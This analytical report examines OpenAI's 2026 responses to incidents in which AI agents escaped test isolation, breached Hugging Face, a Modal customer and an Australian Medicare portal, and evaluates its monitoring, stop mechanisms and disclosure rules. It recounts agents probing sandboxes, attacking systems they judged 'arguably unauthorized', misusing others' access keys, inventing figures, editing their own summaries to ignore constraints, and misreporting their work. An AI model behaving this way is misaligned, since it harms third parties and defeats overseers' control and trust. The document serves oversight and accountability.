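On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had worked together. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the escape and the attack, but not the sightings in May, the decision of 27 June or the six days after 13 July in which OpenAI still had not noticed. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why its staff responded so late.

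That account does identify some indicators that OpenAI could have watched. Investigators searched the records of a training run that had helped produce the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings for weaknesses more often as the run went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI measured how often this happened only after the intrusion. It had been monitoring models' written reasoning for some time, but mainly when staff used models for coding, and much less in research work such as these tests.

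The tasks were another source of trouble. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI had in effect assumed that an agent given an impossible task would fail harmlessly. It could have tested this easily by comparing how agents behaved on solved and unsolved tasks.

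OpenAI points out that customers do not use models in these conditions. In its later experiments, the software and instructions that customers receive made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. This is reassuring about released products, but it also means that OpenAI had given some of its most capable models the least protection and relied entirely on isolation to justify this.

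Under the plan of action in the technical report, the responsible teams have 30 minutes after a severe alert pages them to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the presumption behind the decision of 27 June. On 19 July the 30-minute deadline would have fallen at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that its earlier response plan was not clear enough about this.

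### The replay

OpenAI later ran the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they breached Hugging Face. Suppose responders had then taken as long as they did on 19 July:

0.5 hours to detect + 5.5 hours to respond = 6 hours, which is less than 30

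On these figures, OpenAI would have stopped the agents with a day to spare, provided that the new 30-minute rule, or something like it, made staff act on the alert. The replay tested only the alert, and the staff who received an alert on 27 June let the test continue.

Catching one known case is also weak evidence that the monitors would catch unknown ones. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at recognising this type of behaviour. If the replayed system inherited those improvements, OpenAI was partly testing it on a case that had been used to improve it.

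The July agents were also easy for a monitor that reads reasoning to catch, because they wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against its goal.

The result also depends on the starting point the replay used. The technical report dates the agents' return to the internet to 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems. It also describes an agent that broke out late on 9 July, which fits the figure of 30 hours better. If the replay measured from that second escape, the alert would have come about half a day after agents entered a system belonging to the first victim, a customer of the cloud company Modal, so it might have protected Hugging Face but not that customer.

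OpenAI has better tests available. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming alongside the replays. More replays would also help. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the monitors caught all 80 in replays, the upper bound on their miss rate would fall to about 4%, provided that the cases were independent and OpenAI had not tuned the monitors on them. METR has agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring during its largest reinforcement learning run, so an outsider may soon be able to report on cases that the company did not choose.

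### The training run of 20 September

The next major test of OpenAI's monitoring came on 20 September, two months after the July intrusion, when a research model in training got past the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The critical assumption was again that a model in a closed environment could not reach the internet.

This time detection was fast. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that an automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

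Business Today's account of the same event mentions the quick alert and quick human response, but not the failed stop. A reader who saw only those two figures would think the plan had succeeded. A company that publishes its detection times should therefore also publish the time until the activity ended.

The August plan of action called for a pause within 30 minutes unless the responders could show that the alert was false. The delay of two and a half hours was five times that limit. The responders may have believed that the automatic stop had worked, or they may have struggled to find a manual one. A drill would reveal both problems. If a company tested its automatic stop every week on a harmless run, a fault could go unnoticed for at most a week.

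### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's agents also got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which delivers the country's health and social payments. They reached both public and non-public files. This violated the assumption that agents would stay within the parts of other people's systems that were open to them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in September, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency.

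Those 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to find the breach and the time it then took to tell anyone. If OpenAI found the breach on day 80, its monitoring was poor but its notification was prompt. If it found the breach in the first week, the agency went eleven weeks without the warning it needed to check its systems and change its passwords. Slow detection and slow notification need different remedies, so a plan should record the two intervals separately.

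Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had broken into three real companies during tests of its hacking ability. It found the cases by searching 141,006 past test runs in which Claude had internet access. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no such access, but someone had configured the tests wrongly. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

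That distinction fairly describes Claude's motives, since a model that believes it is in a closed exercise may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. The distinction matters less to the plan, because someone needs to check the network settings before each run if the test is safe only while they are correct, whatever the model intends.

The breach rate was low, at about one in 47,000 runs. But Tom's Hardware notes that developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, and 300,000 runs at that rate would produce about six breaches. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Meta also disclosed similar incidents, and that both companies' cases involved tests by the same security firm, Irregular. A plan that relies on a contractor's test environment makes an assumption about that contractor, and one mistake in that environment can affect every client.

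### The incidents compared

| Incident | Assumption that failed | Detection delay | Corrective action | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Isolation keeps agents under test off the internet | 11.5 days from renewed internet access to the alert of 19 July, after earlier warnings | Stop the tests, then shut down the research model | 5.5 hours to begin stopping the tests, 6 days to stop all work on the research model |
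| Training run, 20 September | Network restrictions keep a model in training off the internet | Up to 18 minutes until a person acknowledged the alert | Automatic stop, which failed, then a manual stop | About 2.5 hours |
| Medicare portal | Agents stay out of non-public parts of other people's systems | Unknown, but at most 84 days | Notify the agency | 84 days, including the time to detect the breach |
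| Anthropic's tests | The test environment has no internet access | Probably months | Search past runs and disclose the breaches | Too late to stop the runs, which had ended |

Between July and September, OpenAI's detection delay fell from days to minutes, while its response time only halved. Detection took up about 98% of the time between the renewed escape and the first attempt to stop the tests in the July case, but only about a tenth in September. Even an instant alert would have shortened the September incident by less than 20 minutes, so OpenAI had more to gain from a reliable stop, such as the 35-second system it announced in November.

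Two incidents cannot establish a trend, particularly when one involved a test and the other a training run. The four in the table are also far from typical, because the public hears mainly about incidents that reached someone else's systems. Tom's Hardware cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including failed attempts, and that most had caused no real-world harm. The table makes detection look worse than it was if monitors stopped many of these other incidents within seconds, or better if some went unnoticed.

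### Paused training and the conditions for resuming

OpenAI's corrective actions went well beyond stopping individual runs. The day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different pre-release model after an escape, the broadcaster KQED reports. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. In August it delayed some of its largest training runs and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

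By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was off, but on 29 July they shut down one more saved version, which had been in light use. Shutting down a model as a corrective action depends on a complete list of where its copies are running, and a company can check that list before a shutdown is needed.

After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. A spokesperson said that training would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards and improvements in alignment. No outsider could tell when OpenAI had met this condition, because the statement includes no test or required result.

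OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, gave some support for that confidence. OpenAI had built offline training environments and used its strongest models to attack their boundaries. The models found weaknesses in the isolation of individual machines, the barriers to the internet, and the separation between tasks. The post then discusses resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

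This test was much better evidence than the early July repair, in which staff had mainly closed known routes. But OpenAI described the test only after running it. If it had announced in September that it would not restart training until its strongest model had failed to find a new way out in, say, 1,000 attempts, readers in October could have compared the result with that commitment.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

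On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the passages thezvi reproduces, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

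OpenAI had assumed that a newer model would be at least as well aligned as its predecessor. Internal tests showed that this was false, and OpenAI acted before any customer had the model, so this is the only case in which detection and correction both came in time. It was also the easiest case, because nothing was happening outside the company and managers could take as long as they liked to decide.

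The decision suggests a simple threshold, that a new model should not score worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. The limit would need to be strict, because if a company tolerated 5% more deception with each release, deception would rise by 63% over ten releases. OpenAI has not committed to such a rule, and it hopes to use the same underlying model for further training.

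### Whether any written plan had prescribed these actions

The stop of 20 September is the closest match between a written rule and an action. The August plan of action called for a pause of "the relevant activity", and staff eventually stopped the run. OpenAI also suspended work on all its most capable models, which the plan did not call for.

OpenAI's main policy for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The theft of code from Hugging Face was nowhere near that scale, and the framework's capability levels do not specify what an engineer should do when an agent escapes from a test.

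Whether OpenAI had followed the framework before July is a separate dispute. In February, safety experts claimed that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. The models in the July incident reportedly worked alone for days, so by then they seem to have met OpenAI's own condition for the extra safeguards. The company could object that the framework is mainly about deployment and that this was a test.

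OpenAI attributed its decision about the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the model's poor results on alignment tests, and Altman described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. That sounds more like ordinary quality control than a planned response to a threshold, although the framework's rule that safeguards must be sufficient before deployment could in principle have applied to the release.

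OpenAI improvised most of its largest corrective actions. The more detailed written rules came later: its guidelines on safety cases for training appeared on 28 September, after the pause had begun, and the federal practices on agent incidents followed in October. This is encouraging in one respect, because OpenAI did more than its plans required and accepted commercial costs. But nobody outside the company could have predicted the pauses or can infer from them what would cause the next one. A management team under more financial pressure could continue training after an identical incident without breaking any published commitment.

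### Rules for disclosing misalignment

OpenAI's disclosure rules also followed an embarrassing Reuters report in early September that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known. According to Fortune, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

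OpenAI had signed the European Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly, so it was unclear whether the deadlines applied.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, such as those that affect other organisations, have no fixed timetable.

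ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that each report covers what happened, any harm, and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. The company can publish a report before it has found a remedy, which removes a common reason for delay. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

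OpenAI released six incident reports with the rules. In one incident, a model that could not find some earnings figures used other people's exposed access keys without permission, and when that failed, it invented the figures. In another, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI saw this happen 27 times. The oldest incident dated from October 2025, so the public learned of it about eleven months later. OpenAI warned that the six reports were not a full list and did not show how often such incidents happen. Outsiders can use the reports to look for failed assumptions, but they cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how many runs OpenAI examined.

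The main weakness is that the most serious cases have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have gone into the track for large investigations. Such cases take time to understand, but OpenAI could make it a rule to publish a short notice first. It did this in July, when it announced its involvement one day after making the connection and published the technical report 36 days later.

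There should be a separate, shorter deadline for notifying affected organisations, because they may have to secure their systems long before anyone can explain the model's behaviour. A rule might require OpenAI to contact them within 24 hours of finding evidence of access. The published timetable has no such limit, so another 84-day wait like the one in Australia could still comply with it.
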